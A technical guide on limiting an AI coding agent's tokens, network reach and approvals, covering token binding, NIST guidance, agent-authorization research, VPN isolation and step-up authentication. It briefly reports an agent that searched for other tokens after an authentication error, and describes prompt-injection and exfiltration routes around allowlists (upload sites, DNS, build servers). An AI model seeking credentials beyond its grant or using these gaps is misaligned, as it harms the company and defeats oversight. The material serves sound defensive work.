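A token that names both the developer and the agent may still give access to too many repositories, last for months or work on a thief's computer. The company has to limit permissions, time and device separately, because a strict limit on one doesn't make up for a loose limit on another. An agent with a one-hour token for all 40 repositories has plenty of time to copy them, and a 90-day token for a single repository is still worth stealing.

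### Scopes and audiences

A scope such as `code:write` usually permits one kind of action on everything the user can access. The company can define narrower scopes, like `billing-app:push` in the delegated token, but it then needs one for every combination of repository and action. With 40 repositories and three actions, it would need 120 scopes, and more to limit the agent to specific branches.

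The audience field, `aud`, protects against a hostile service. Suppose the agent sends a token to an internal wiki that an attacker controls. If the token's `aud` field identifies the wiki as the recipient, the attacker can't use the token at the code-hosting service, as long as that service checks the field.

### A broad and a narrow request for the same task

Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396 in 2023, let a program describe the access it wants in a structured form. Here is a conventional request for the example developer's task:

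```text
scope=code:read code:write internal:access
```

It asks to read and change every repository she can open, and to use any internal service. A structured request for the same task could look like this:

```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "repository",
    "locations": ["code-hosting"],
    "identifier": "billing-app",
    "actions": ["read", "push"],
    "branches": ["fix-rounding"]
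  },
  {
    "type": "internal-service",
    "locations": ["test-db", "build-server", "log-server"],
    "actions": ["read", "run-tests"]
  }
]
```

The authorization server uses the `type` field to determine which other fields to expect. RFC 9396 defines some common ones, including `locations`, `actions` and `identifier`. The company adds `branches` in its own definition of a repository request. The developer can approve the whole request once, and the authorization server can then issue a separate token for each service with only the details that service needs.

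The narrow form takes more work because the company has to define each type and write its rules, and the services have to enforce them. If the code-hosting service can't enforce the branch limit, the broker has to.

These limits can get lost when one internal service calls another. Suppose the agent asks the build server to run tests, and the build server has to query the test database. If the build server forwards the agent's access token, every service that receives it might reuse it. If the build server uses its own account instead, the database can't tell whose request it is answering, and the build server becomes a confused deputy. Transaction Tokens, a design from the IETF's OAuth working group, address this problem:

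1. The build server validates the agent's access token.
2. It sends that token to the company's transaction token service, along with details of the request.
3. The service returns a signed token that records the developer, the program making the request and the purpose, such as one particular test run. The token typically lasts for minutes at most.
4. The build server passes the new token to the database, which checks it before answering.

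The method works only among systems that trust the same transaction token service, so it suits a company's internal network better than outside applications. *AI-Auth* (2026), an Internet-Draft on applying existing standards to agents, has a similar aim and requires systems to preserve the user's context for authorization decisions and audit records.

### How long the token lasts

The example developer's code-hosting token covers 40 repositories for 90 days (2,160 hours), which amounts to 86,400 repository-hours of access. A one-hour task in one repository needs one repository-hour.

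| Token | Repositories | Hours | Repository-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As issued | 40 | 2,160 | 86,400 |
| Limited to one repository | 1 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| Limited to one hour | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Limited in both ways | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This measure is misleading for a fast agent because it makes shortening the token's lifetime look far more effective than narrowing its access. If copying a repository takes a minute, an agent can copy all 40 in 40 minutes, so the one-hour limit alone protects none of them. The time limit matters more when a thief finds the token later, in an old log or a leaked backup.

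The measure also gives every repository the same weight, although one may hold the code that pays suppliers and another the canteen menu, and it counts an hour of reading the same as an hour of deleting. It leaves out effects outside the repository, although a push may start an automated build that runs with much wider credentials than the agent's. The company should therefore use repository-hours only to spot excessive tokens, not to rank their risks.

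A short-lived credential expires soon after the server issues it. The server issues a just-in-time credential only when a task needs it, after checking the request against policy. The two often go together, but a tool that automatically renews a 15-minute token all day has continuous access. In the example, the broker also renews a 15-minute token, but its authority to do so ends at 3 p.m. Anyone who stole one of the broker's tokens could use it to access one repository for at most 15 minutes.

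If a task outlasts its token, the agent's next push fails. One of Anthropic's agents responded to an authentication error by searching for other tokens, so short token lifetimes work best when the agent can't access other credentials. The broker should also return a clear message that the token has expired, which gives the agent a reason to stop and ask.

### Binding a token to a key

Two methods tie a token to a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. A third protects browser sessions in a similar way.

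**DPoP**, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, adds a signed proof to each request.

1. The program creates a pair of keys, a private one that it keeps and a public one that it can share.
2. When it requests a token, it attaches a short message containing the public key, signed with the private key.
3. The authorization server checks the signature and ties the token to a fingerprint of the public key.
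4. For every request to a service, the program signs a new proof covering the type of request, the address, the time and the token.
5. The service checks that the proof matches both the request and the fingerprint.

NIST considers that DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft, for people and software alike.

**Mutual TLS** puts the proof in the encrypted connection. TLS is the protocol behind HTTPS, and normally only the server presents a certificate.

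1. The program connects to the authorization server, presents a certificate of its own and proves that it holds the matching private key.
2. The authorization server ties the token to a fingerprint of that certificate.
3. The program connects to the service with the same certificate.
4. The service compares the certificate with the fingerprint before it accepts the token.

This suits programs that already have certificates, for instance from SPIRE. It works less well with a broker that decrypts traffic, because the broker ends one encrypted connection and starts another, so it has to hold the certificate's private key.

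**Device Bound Session Credentials** protect browser cookies.

1. After login, the site asks the browser to create a pair of keys, preferably in the laptop's security chip.
2. The browser sends the public key, and the site links it to the session and sets a cookie that lasts only a few minutes.
3. When the cookie expires, the browser signs a challenge from the site.
4. The site checks the signature and issues another short-lived cookie.

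The browser doesn't sign every request, so a stolen cookie still works until it expires. After that, the thief can't renew it.

Binding stops a stolen token from working on another machine, but it doesn't stop an agent from using the token on the developer's own machine. An agent that runs the developer's command-line tool gets a valid proof with every request, because the tool signs for whoever runs it. If the agent controls her browser, it also gets a fresh cookie whenever the browser renews one.

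| Credential | A thief uses a copy on another computer | An agent uses it on the developer's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Works | Works |
| Token bound with DPoP or mutual TLS | Fails without the private key | Works if the agent can use the key or the tool that holds it |
| Cookie with a device-bound session | Works for minutes at most | Works through her browser |

The protection against theft depends on where the key is stored. If the tool keeps its private key in an ordinary file, a program that can read the token can probably read the key too. A security chip keeps the key from leaving the laptop, but it may still sign for any program running under the developer's account. Malware could have the chip sign DPoP proofs with future timestamps, then send them to another machine. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent random value that the service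 supplied.

In the example, the broker keeps the private key outside the virtual machine along with the token, so the agent can't copy either.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, a website chat tool owned by Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, so the attackers didn't need anyone's password or second factor. Google's Threat Intelligence Group dated the theft to 8–18 August and found that the attackers searched the copied data for more credentials, such as cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

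Bound tokens would have failed on the attackers' computers unless the attackers had also taken the private keys. They could plausibly have done so, because they had got into Drift's cloud environment, where the keys might have been stored beside the tokens. If the keys had been kept in hardware, the attackers would have had to send their requests from inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft had a better chance of noticing.

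Short token lifetimes would have helped only if they also applied to refresh tokens. Even if each access token expires after an hour, a thief with a long-lived refresh token can keep obtaining new ones until the theft is complete. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss however long the tokens lasted, since a chat tool may not need to read every old support case.

None of the binding methods would have restrained Drift itself, because it held the tokens legitimately. They would not restrain the example developer's agent either when it runs in her account, for the same reason.

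### What NIST recommends for tokens

NIST (2026) announced on 15 September that its guidelines on protecting tokens, IR 8587, are final. NIST wrote them with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and revised the draft after nearly 250 public comments, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines*. They are intended for federal agencies and their cloud providers, and compliance is voluntary unless a policy or agreement requires it.

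The draft, which Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, set out for comment, covers all three limits:

- Access tokens should last no more than one hour, though providers should let customers change the limit.
- Every token must name its audience, and services must reject tokens whose audience is missing or wrong.
- The issuing server must limit each token's scope to the minimum that the intended operation needs.
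- Refresh tokens for software should come with device registration and checks for compromise, and with proof of possession where possible.
- Providers and agencies should consider single-use or very short-lived tokens for high-risk applications.

The example developer's 90-day token lasts 2,160 times as long as the draft recommends. However, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), the guidelines mainly cover tokens that an issuer signs with a private key and services check with a public one. A code-hosting token is often a random string that the service looks up in its database, so it falls outside the guidelines' main scope. Because the service checks its database on every request, it can cancel such a token immediately, but nobody will cancel it until someone notices the misuse.

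Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* reports that the final version gives providers more choice in how they isolate signing keys and adds high-level considerations for AI agents. Neither Biometric Update nor MeriTalk lists the one-hour limit among the changes.

The draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid allows providers to adjust a token's lifetime when other protections are in place, and it suggests that device-bound sessions could justify longer sessions. This is reasonable against thieves on other computers. But binding offers no protection against an agent on the developer's own laptop, and a longer session gives that agent more time to act. A company that allows such agents should keep lifetimes short even for bound tokens.

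The guidelines also cover forged tokens, which these limits don't prevent because someone who can sign new tokens can choose their lifetime, their scope and the key they are bound to. In NIST's example, foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The defence is to protect the signing keys and make each service check that the right key signed the token.

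### Can anyone list the permissions in advance?

A sceptical engineer may still object that nobody knows in advance what an agent will need, so narrow requests such as the one for `billing-app` would work only in examples. The agent may discover halfway through a task that the bug is in another team's library, and after enough failed tasks the company would go back to broad tokens.

Researchers have proposed at least three relevant designs, which differ mainly in whether someone has to predict the agent's operations.

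#### Deriving the permissions from the task

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's permissions can be derived from its task. OAuth scopes control which tool an agent may use but not the values it supplies, so a user who wants to send Bob $100 has to let the agent make transfers of any amount to anyone. Structured requests can include the amount and the recipient, but the paper objects that each call would then need its own approval. Some values also aren't known in advance, as when the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account.

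Their system, PAuth, handles that payment as follows:

1. The user submits the task in plain language, and each bank receives it.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into a formula for the payment it should expect, which is the Citi balance divided by four, paid to Citi.
3. Citi returns the balance in a signed envelope that records where the value came from.
4. The agent requests the payment, and Chase checks it against the formula and the envelope.

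If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100. It asks the user about a payment of $101 or a payment to any other recipient. The language model runs only in the second step, so an attacker can't use a prompt to make the final check allow a different amount.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping, and on 634 adversarial calls that changed values, swapped tools or skipped conditions. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls. They built the benchmark themselves by extending AgentDojo, so the perfect score doesn't show how PAuth would handle attacks they didn't think of.

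The assumptions matter more for a coding agent. PAuth needs an unambiguous task, a user who reviews it carefully and a model that translates it correctly. Every service must also run a language model and receive the text of the task. Unlike "pay a quarter of my balance", which determines the exact payment, "fix the rounding error in the billing code" doesn't determine which files the agent should change. PAuth would probably have to ask the developer about many of the agent's calls, and Sharma and colleagues themselves warn that users who are constantly asked for confirmation turn on automatic approval.

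#### Limiting resources instead of operations

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, agree with the engineer that it is infeasible to list every operation an agent may perform. They propose limiting the resources the agent can reach instead, using access rules the company already has.

Their framework represents those rules as a graph of relationships. For example, the graph can record that the developer belongs to the billing team and that the billing team may edit the billing repository. The framework then adds to the graph the agent, the developer's delegation to it and the resources that the delegation covers. A request succeeds only if the existing rules allow it and the delegation is valid for the requested resource. A delegation can carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement to be on the corporate network. If the agent delegates to a second agent, the second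 gets the same access or less.

This is close to the three-permission rule for delegated tokens, but the company doesn't have to rewrite its policies for agents. Ibrahim and Li support the design with formal proofs and measure how much it slows access checks on large synthetic sets of rules. The measurements help show whether the checks are fast enough for a company to use, but not how much harm the checks prevent.

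#### Resources that the agent acquires during the task

A list of resources can also go out of date while the agent works, because the agent may create new ones. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent allowed to spend $20 on one read-only cloud computer. The payment, amount and receipt pass every check, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential, which gives the agent far more access than the task allowed.

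In their design, a broker holds whatever the provider returns. The broker uses the provider's records to determine what the new resource can do, then checks whether this, combined with everything else the agent has acquired, stays within the task's limits. If it does, the broker keeps the underlying credential and gives the agent a reference that works only through the broker. Checking everything together catches some evasions that a budget would miss. For example, four free computers fit any budget but may exceed a limit of one computer, and a refund returns the money without cancelling the credential.

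In tests on five kinds of resource, the design accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also connected it to Docker, software that runs containers. Both safe test cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized request to start a container. These tests were small, and their cases were fixed in advance. The safety proofs assume that every acquisition goes through the broker and that the provider's records are authentic. Zhu and Wang also audited 32 units of material from five outside sources, and none supplied by itself all the information the broker would need. A company would have to supply the missing information before it could use the design.

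#### How far the objection holds

The engineer is right about individual commands, but the company only has to limit access to resources, and the example developer knows which ones her task needs. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes a similar separation, between what an agent may do and what it decides to try, in the design tenets NIST published on 27 October 2026. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten tenets.

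If the bug turns out to be in another team's library, the broker refuses the agent's request and asks the developer to approve more access. She can add read access to that repository for the rest of the hour, without reopening the other 38. The company can also base the next request on what earlier agents used for similar tasks, after removing anything they shouldn't have touched. Limiting access this way causes some interruptions and failed runs. For exploratory work, where nobody knows yet which repositories the agent will need, the company can start it with broad read access to code that isn't sensitive and no permission to change anything.

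A harder problem is that permitted actions can add up to something nobody meant to permit. Reading one customer's record to reproduce a bug may be fine, but reading 50,000 is a data breach, and a token that allows the first usually allows the second. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and recommends deciding on each action separately instead of trusting the agent once at the start. The two main unsolved problems it names are limiting what actions can add up to and enforcing decisions while the agent runs. The broker can cap the number of records or requests per hour, which also slows a fast agent down, but someone has to set the cap high enough for legitimate tasks.

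## Restricting network access from the VPN and to the internet

A narrow token doesn't limit access to a service that requires no token. The example developer's agent can now use only one repository, but its virtual machine still shares her laptop's VPN connection, so the agent can contact all 600 internal hosts. Some of them may answer any request from an internal address. The company therefore has to limit where the agent's traffic can go.

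### Why every program shares the VPN

A laptop's operating system routes network traffic mainly by destination, using a routing table that matches ranges of addresses to network connections. When the VPN client connects, it creates a virtual network interface, which programs use like a physical network card, and adds routes that lead to it. Data for an internal address then goes through the tunnel, whichever program sends it. The gateway at the other end receives the traffic with the laptop's internal address and normally can't distinguish what the developer's browser sent from what an agent sent.

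Linux can separate programs with network namespaces, each of which has its own interfaces and routes. *Routing & Network Namespace Integration*, from the documentation for the VPN program WireGuard, explains that ordinary processes share one namespace. An administrator can create a second namespace with a single interface. Programs in that namespace, and any programs they start, can then use only that interface. Containers usually have their own namespace, but container software often connects it to the laptop's network by default.

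A virtual machine also has its own routing table, but its traffic still leaves through the laptop. In a common setup, the laptop forwards this traffic as if one of the laptop's own programs had sent it, so traffic to an internal address goes through the VPN.

### How an agent joins two networks

Companies put firewalls between the internet and their internal networks so that outsiders can't contact internal hosts. An agent that reads a public web page and then queries an internal host connects the two networks. The laptop starts both connections, and the firewall allows each of them. An instruction on the web page can influence the internal query, and the agent can send the answer out in its next web request. The agent in WIRED's disputed account of the Pentagon contractor had access to both the internet and the internal network.

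Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's main publication on the subject, that firewalls at the edge of a network are less useful against attacks from inside it. Companies have traditionally given users access to many resources once they are on the internal network, which makes it easy for an intruder to move from one system to the next.

### Full and split tunnels

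A full-tunnel VPN sends all of the laptop's traffic through the company's network, including visits to public websites. A split-tunnel VPN sends only traffic for internal addresses that way, and the rest goes directly to the internet.

NIST's SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for contractors that handle sensitive government information, requires them to prevent split tunnelling. Truyo's *SC.L2-3.13.7* reproduces NIST's explanation that users may want split tunnelling to reach local printers or file servers, but that it also allows unauthorized outside connections, which make attacks and data theft easier. Contractors therefore have to turn it off and stop users from turning it back on.

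A full-tunnel VPN lets the company inspect and filter the agent's internet traffic. It doesn't separate the company network from the internet, though, because the agent can reach both through the same tunnel.

| Setup | Internal hosts the agent can reach | Route to the internet | Where the company can filter internet traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tunnel | 600 | Through the company | At its gateway |
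| Split tunnel | 600 | Directly from the laptop | Only on the laptop |
| Separate network with a short list of destinations | 3 | Through a proxy, to listed sites | At the proxy |

Both kinds of tunnel apply to the whole laptop. Pro Custodibus' *Using WireGuard For Specific Apps on Linux* (2023) recommends network namespaces for sending only some programs' traffic through a VPN. A namespace suits an agent better than a rule that names the agent program, because the other programs the agent runs, such as Git and package installers, stay in its namespace.

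### Where per-application access comes from

Google did much to establish the practice of giving users access to single applications instead of a whole network. Ward and Beyer's *BeyondCorp* (2014) explains that the company was giving up its privileged internal network because attackers who get past the firewall around such a network can reach what is inside relatively easily. Google's *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* describes the result, in which new employees work without a VPN and get access based on their identity and their computer.

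*BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes the access proxy in front of Google's internal applications. The proxy identifies the user and the device, then applies company-wide rules, such as one that stops poorly secured devices from submitting source code. Each application checks finer permissions, such as whether the user may change a particular record. Cittadini and colleagues found that this combination worked better than putting every rule in the proxy, which may lack the necessary information about each application. The people who built the system wrote the article, so it is better evidence that a large company can run such a system than of how many attacks the system stops.

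Rose and colleagues turned similar ideas into general guidance on zero trust, under which access to one resource should not automatically give access to another. They divide access control between a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which opens or blocks the connection. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* documents example systems the agency built with 24 collaborators, so a company doesn't have to design its own from scratch.

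Google's proxy would not by itself distinguish an agent from its user. Cittadini and colleagues explain that command-line tools on a laptop can use the laptop's certificate. An agent that runs those tools in the developer's account would therefore pass the device check, and the developer's login would satisfy the user check. Rose and colleagues define the party requesting access as a combination of user, application and device. For an agent, the company has to check the application too, using the agent's own identity.

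In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom applied this approach to agents in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; announced in CISA, 2026). The agencies recommend isolating agents, dividing networks into segments and using a central policy decision point to check identity and authorization for every request. They also tell companies to align these controls with NIST's zero trust guidance.

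One of their invented scenarios shows why a single check at startup is not enough. A company lets a customer support agent use a scheduling tool from another supplier, and an attacker compromises the tool. The agent keeps relying on the permissions it received at startup, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions. Because the network is poorly segmented, the attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

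The agencies also want companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Fixing billing code on a separate branch may qualify if a colleague reviews the fix before release, but working on the live billing system would not.

### Building the agent's network

The example developer's company can limit the agent's network in four steps.

1. It removes the virtual machine's ordinary routes to the VPN and the internet. The virtual machine can now connect only to two programs outside it, the credential broker and an outgoing web proxy.
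2. It blocks every destination by default. The broker, the web proxy and the laptop's firewall enforce this outside the virtual machine, so the agent can't change the rules even if it gains administrator rights inside.
3. It allows the destinations that the task needs.
4. It sends internal requests through an access proxy that checks the user, the agent and the device for each application.

The finished list is short:

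| Destination | What the agent may do there | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `test-db` | Query test data | Access proxy and database |
| `build-server` | Start tests and read the results | Access proxy and build server |
| `log-server` | Read the test system's logs | Access proxy and log server |
| Code hosting | Read one repository and push to one branch | Credential broker |
| The model provider | Send requests to the AI model | Web proxy |
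| The company's package store | Download packages | Web proxy |
| Anything else | Nothing | Blocked by default |

It is easy to forget the model provider, but an agent that uses a hosted model can't work without this outside access.

When the agent runs a command to start the tests, the request goes through five stages:

1. The command connects to the broker, since the virtual machine has no other route to internal hosts.
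2. The broker checks that `build-server` is on the list. It adds the delegated token and connects to the access proxy with the laptop's certificate.
3. The access proxy checks that the developer and the agent may both use the build server, that the task's grant includes it and that the laptop meets company policy.
4. The access proxy removes the token and forwards the request, along with the identities it has verified.
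5. The build server checks that the request came from the access proxy, then applies its own rules about which tests the agent may start.

Google's proxy also removes the user's credential before forwarding a request, so that the application behind the proxy can't reuse the credential to make its own requests.

The test database needs extra work because database programs usually don't communicate in the format that web proxies handle. Google had the same problem with SSH and solved it by wrapping SSH traffic in web requests. For software that expects a direct connection, Google built encrypted tunnels between the two computers, and the access proxy decides whether to allow each tunnel.

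A company with no access proxy can start with a simpler setup by giving the agent its own VPN connection, with a separate key and internal address, and having the gateway allow that address to reach only three hosts. On Linux, WireGuard makes this practical because an administrator can move a VPN interface into the agent's namespace while its encrypted traffic still leaves through the laptop's normal connection. The gateway checks only addresses and ports, so it can't tell whether the agent is reading a table in the test database or deleting it. The database has to control which of those operations the agent can perform.

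### What the three hosts still allow

The agent can no longer contact 597 of the 600 hosts. If a bug report told it to search the internal network, most of its connections would now be refused. But Rose and colleagues warn that an enforcement point can't apply rules to anything beyond it. They compare this to an airport, where everyone who has passed the checkpoint into the boarding area is treated as trusted. The agent can still reach three hosts, and what it can do with them depends on how the company has set them up.

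The agent may be able to get around most of the restriction through the build server, which runs code that the agent helps write. A test can open network connections from the build server instead of the virtual machine. If the build server can reach 150 other internal hosts, the agent can indirectly reach up to 153. If the build server also has open internet access, a test can send data out without going through the web proxy. The company should run the agent's tests in a separate environment with its own short list of allowed destinations and no deployment passwords.

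Developers often fill test databases with copies of real customer records, because realistic data exposes more bugs. An agent with permission to query such a database could read those records, and everything it reads goes to the model provider. Using invented data avoids sending customer records to the provider, although it may not reproduce every bug.

Logs can contain passwords that a program recorded by mistake. They can also contain text from outsiders, such as the name someone typed into a form, so the log server is another route for prompt injection. Read-only access stops the agent from changing the logs, but the agent can still read those passwords and follow instructions injected into the text.

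### How the limits fail

**Allowed sites may accept uploads.** A rule that allows a domain usually lets the agent both send and receive data. Code-hosting sites, cloud storage and many documentation sites let visitors post text or files, so the agent could send data to a stranger's account on an approved site. The attack on Claude Cowork used this method with Anthropic's own address. The proxy should also check the account and the type of request. For a documentation site, it can allow only requests that fetch pages and limit what the requested web addresses may contain, because an address can also carry data.

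**Name lookups can carry data out.** Before a program connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The company's DNS server may forward the lookup to a server run by the domain's owner, who then sees the requested name. If that name contains company data, the data has left the company even if the firewall then blocks the connection. The agent's virtual machine should have no general DNS access. The web proxy can look up names instead, after checking them against the list.

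Approving a domain name can also expose internal hosts, because whoever controls the domain can change its address to an internal one, a technique known as DNS rebinding. Codex's proxy blocks public names that resolve to private addresses, but OpenAI says this check only reduces the risk. Preventing rebinding completely would require the connection to use the exact address that the proxy checked. Where hostile DNS is a concern, OpenAI recommends additional limits at a lower level of the network.

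**Broad allowlist entries can allow more sites than intended.** An administrator may write `*.example.com` to allow a supplier's download site. If that domain belongs to a hosting company that gives every customer a subdomain, the rule also allows all the other customers' sites, including those of any attacker who opens an account. In Codex, a lone `*` allows every public host that no other rule blocks.

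Codex blocks private addresses by default, and a user can add an exception for one exact address. OpenAI's internal sample configuration instead allows connections to programs on the same computer through a broader setting, which OpenAI says also permits wider access to private networks. A company that copies the sample should test what the agent can reach with the VPN on.

Entries also go out of date. The agencies warn that incomplete or outdated lists can give agents more access than the company intended. For example, a supplier may let a listed domain expire, and someone else may buy it.

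**Some internal services accept requests from any internal address.** The access proxy protects such a service only if there is no other way to reach it, and a test on the build server might be able to connect directly. Cittadini and colleagues consider it essential that each application can verify that its traffic came through the proxy. Google's proxy and applications authenticate each other over an encrypted connection, which also prevents anyone from forging the identity information the proxy adds. An old application that can't do this needs a firewall rule that allows connections only from the proxy.

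**The proxies may be vulnerable themselves.** The broker and the web proxy both process requests from an agent that an attacker may control, and they have access that the agent lacks, so a flaw in either one could give an attacker its secrets and network access. The company should keep these programs small and up to date, and give each its own firewall rules. If the web proxy can't reach internal hosts and the broker can't reach arbitrary websites, a flaw in either one doesn't connect the internal network to the internet.

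A proxy that accepts connections from other computers is another risk, because those computers can then use its access. Codex's proxy normally accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. OpenAI labels the setting that changes this as dangerous.

### What the limits cost

Blocked destinations interrupt ordinary work. A test that needs a new package can't run if the virtual machine can't download it. If the agent can't open the current documentation for a library, the model may rely on what it learned in training and use functions that no longer exist. The developer then spends time on errors that the documentation would have prevented. After enough of these failures, she may run the agent in her own account, where none of the limits apply.

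The company can avoid many package failures by installing software before the agent starts. OpenAI does this in Codex's cloud version, which has network access during setup and is offline by default while the agent works. This suits a project whose packages are already known. For packages the agent turns out to need later, the company can run an internal store that copies them from public sites. If the store waits a few days before offering new versions, others have time to discover a malicious release such as the one that hit Nx. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so someone has to be able to waive it.

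Documentation is harder to provide in advance, because nobody knows which pages the agent will need. A stored search index or local copies of the main manuals will cover many questions. For the rest, the developer can look up the page and paste in the relevant part. This takes her time, and the pasted text may still contain a malicious instruction, but it doesn't give the agent anywhere new to send data.

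For an agent that can reach internal hosts, restricting internet access seems worthwhile despite these drawbacks. For one that works on public code in an environment with no secrets or VPN, open internet access may be reasonable, since there is little to steal. A company can also use one agent for internet research and another for work on internal hosts. The developer should check what passes between them, because otherwise the two agents will connect the internal network to the internet just as a single agent would.

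### Who approves an addition

The agent may request a new destination, but it should not be able to approve one or edit the list of allowed destinations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, and that these may include outgoing network connections.

A developer who has to approve every connection may start approving requests without reading them, which NIST calls consent fatigue. She also knows whether the task needs a documentation site, but probably not whether the site accepts uploads or who else can use its subdomains. It makes more sense for someone to review each destination once, before it goes on the list.

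Sending every addition to the security team is slow. If 200 developers each request one addition a week and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take about 33 hours a week, nearly one person's full-time job. Google found that a single team couldn't handle every change to its access proxy. Application owners now maintain their own part of the configuration, while the proxy team runs the system that tests changes and releases them gradually. A separate team owns the overall security policy.

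The example developer's company could divide the decisions in a similar way. The owner of an internal service would approve an agent's access to it, because the owner knows what data it holds and whether it authenticates requests. The security team would approve outside sites and any entry with a wildcard. The developer could add sites only for the current task, and only from a catalogue the security team has already reviewed. Every entry would name the person who requested it and have an expiry date, so that old entries don't accumulate.

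Records of blocked requests help keep the catalogue useful. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network limits block or prompt its staff, and where to adjust the settings. But a frequently requested site isn't necessarily safe, because a malicious instruction in a popular package could send many agents to the same address.

The security team must also be able to remove a destination for everyone at once. When Google discovered a serious flaw in plugins bundled with its Chrome browser, it added a rule to the access proxy that sent outdated browsers to a page with update instructions. The rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes. If each developer kept a separate list of allowed destinations on their laptop, removing a compromised package site could take much longer.

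## Requiring human approval and fresh authentication

Even with narrow tokens and network rules, the example developer's agent could request actions that might do harm at the wrong moment, such as resetting the test database, which other teams also use. Companies usually make the agent ask a person before taking such actions. This works only if the person reads the request and the agent can't approve it by itself. Authentication standards help prevent the agent from approving its own requests, but the evidence on whether people read the requests is discouraging.

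### Which actions need a person

A company can sort actions by whether someone can undo them, how many people and systems they affect, and how sensitive the data or system is. Reading sensitive data counts as irreversible, because nobody can take back a customer record once the agent has sent it to the model's provider. The table covers the example task and some requests that might come up during it.

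| Action | Reversible? | Reach | Sensitivity | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit files in the virtual machine | Yes | One copy of the code | Low | None |
| Push to the `fix-rounding` branch | Yes | One branch | Moderate | None |
| Query invented test data | No, but harmless | The model provider | Low | None |
| Read another team's library | No | The model provider | Moderate | Fresh authentication by the developer |
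| Reset the shared test database | Only from a backup | Every team that uses it | Moderate | Fresh authentication by the developer |
| Merge the fix into the main code | Yes, until release | Everyone who uses the billing code | High | A colleague's review |
| Email a supplier about the bug | No | Another company | Varies | The developer sends it herself |
| Change the live billing database | Often not | Customers | High | Blocked |

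The agent can't request the last action, because the task never needs it. Blocking the action is safer than prompting a person for approval, because a busy person may approve out of habit.

These three criteria can miss actions that weaken later protection. Switching off a log is easy to reverse and affects no customer data, but nobody can reconstruct what happened while it was off. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions. Anthropic's default rules for this mode block switching off logs, along with actions such as mass deletion, running code from unfamiliar repositories and pushing directly to the main branch.

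Some teams that use auto mode still leave certain decisions to people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who checks each step himself when the agent works on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic published these customer stories to promote the feature, but the choices are consistent with the table.

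### A click in the agent's own window

Coding agents usually ask for approval in the window where they work. A click there shows only that a person or program controlled the window. The service that receives the agent's request has no record of the click, so it can't require that click. Other programs running under the developer's account may also be able to turn the prompts off, as the malware in the Nx attack did.

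Approval clicks are still useful for steering the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in, reported by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command.

Step-up authentication requires fresh or stronger proof of identity before a sensitive action. The service or the identity provider sets this requirement, so changing the agent's settings doesn't remove it.

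### The step-up challenge

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) defines a standard way for a service to require fresh authentication. In the example, the service is the access proxy in front of the test database, and the credential broker makes requests for the agent.

1. At 2 p.m., the agent asks to reset the test database. The broker adds a token and sends the request to the access proxy.
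2. The access proxy finds that the developer last authenticated at 9 a.m., which is too long ago for a reset. It refuses and states what it requires.
3. The broker opens the developer's browser at the authorization server and passes on the requirements.
4. The developer touches her hardware key, and the server issues a new token.
5. The broker repeats the request with the new token.
6. The access proxy checks the time and method of the new login, then forwards the request.

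The refusal in the second step could state the requirements like this:

```text
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  max_age="300", acr_values="hardware-key"
```

The `max_age` field sets the maximum time since the user last responded to an authentication prompt, here 300 seconds. At 2 p.m., the morning login is 18,000 seconds old. The `acr_values` field lists acceptable kinds of authentication, using names that the company defines. The token's `auth_time` and `acr` claims record when and how the user authenticated. Renewing a token doesn't change either claim, so the broker can renew tokens all afternoon without making the morning login look recent.

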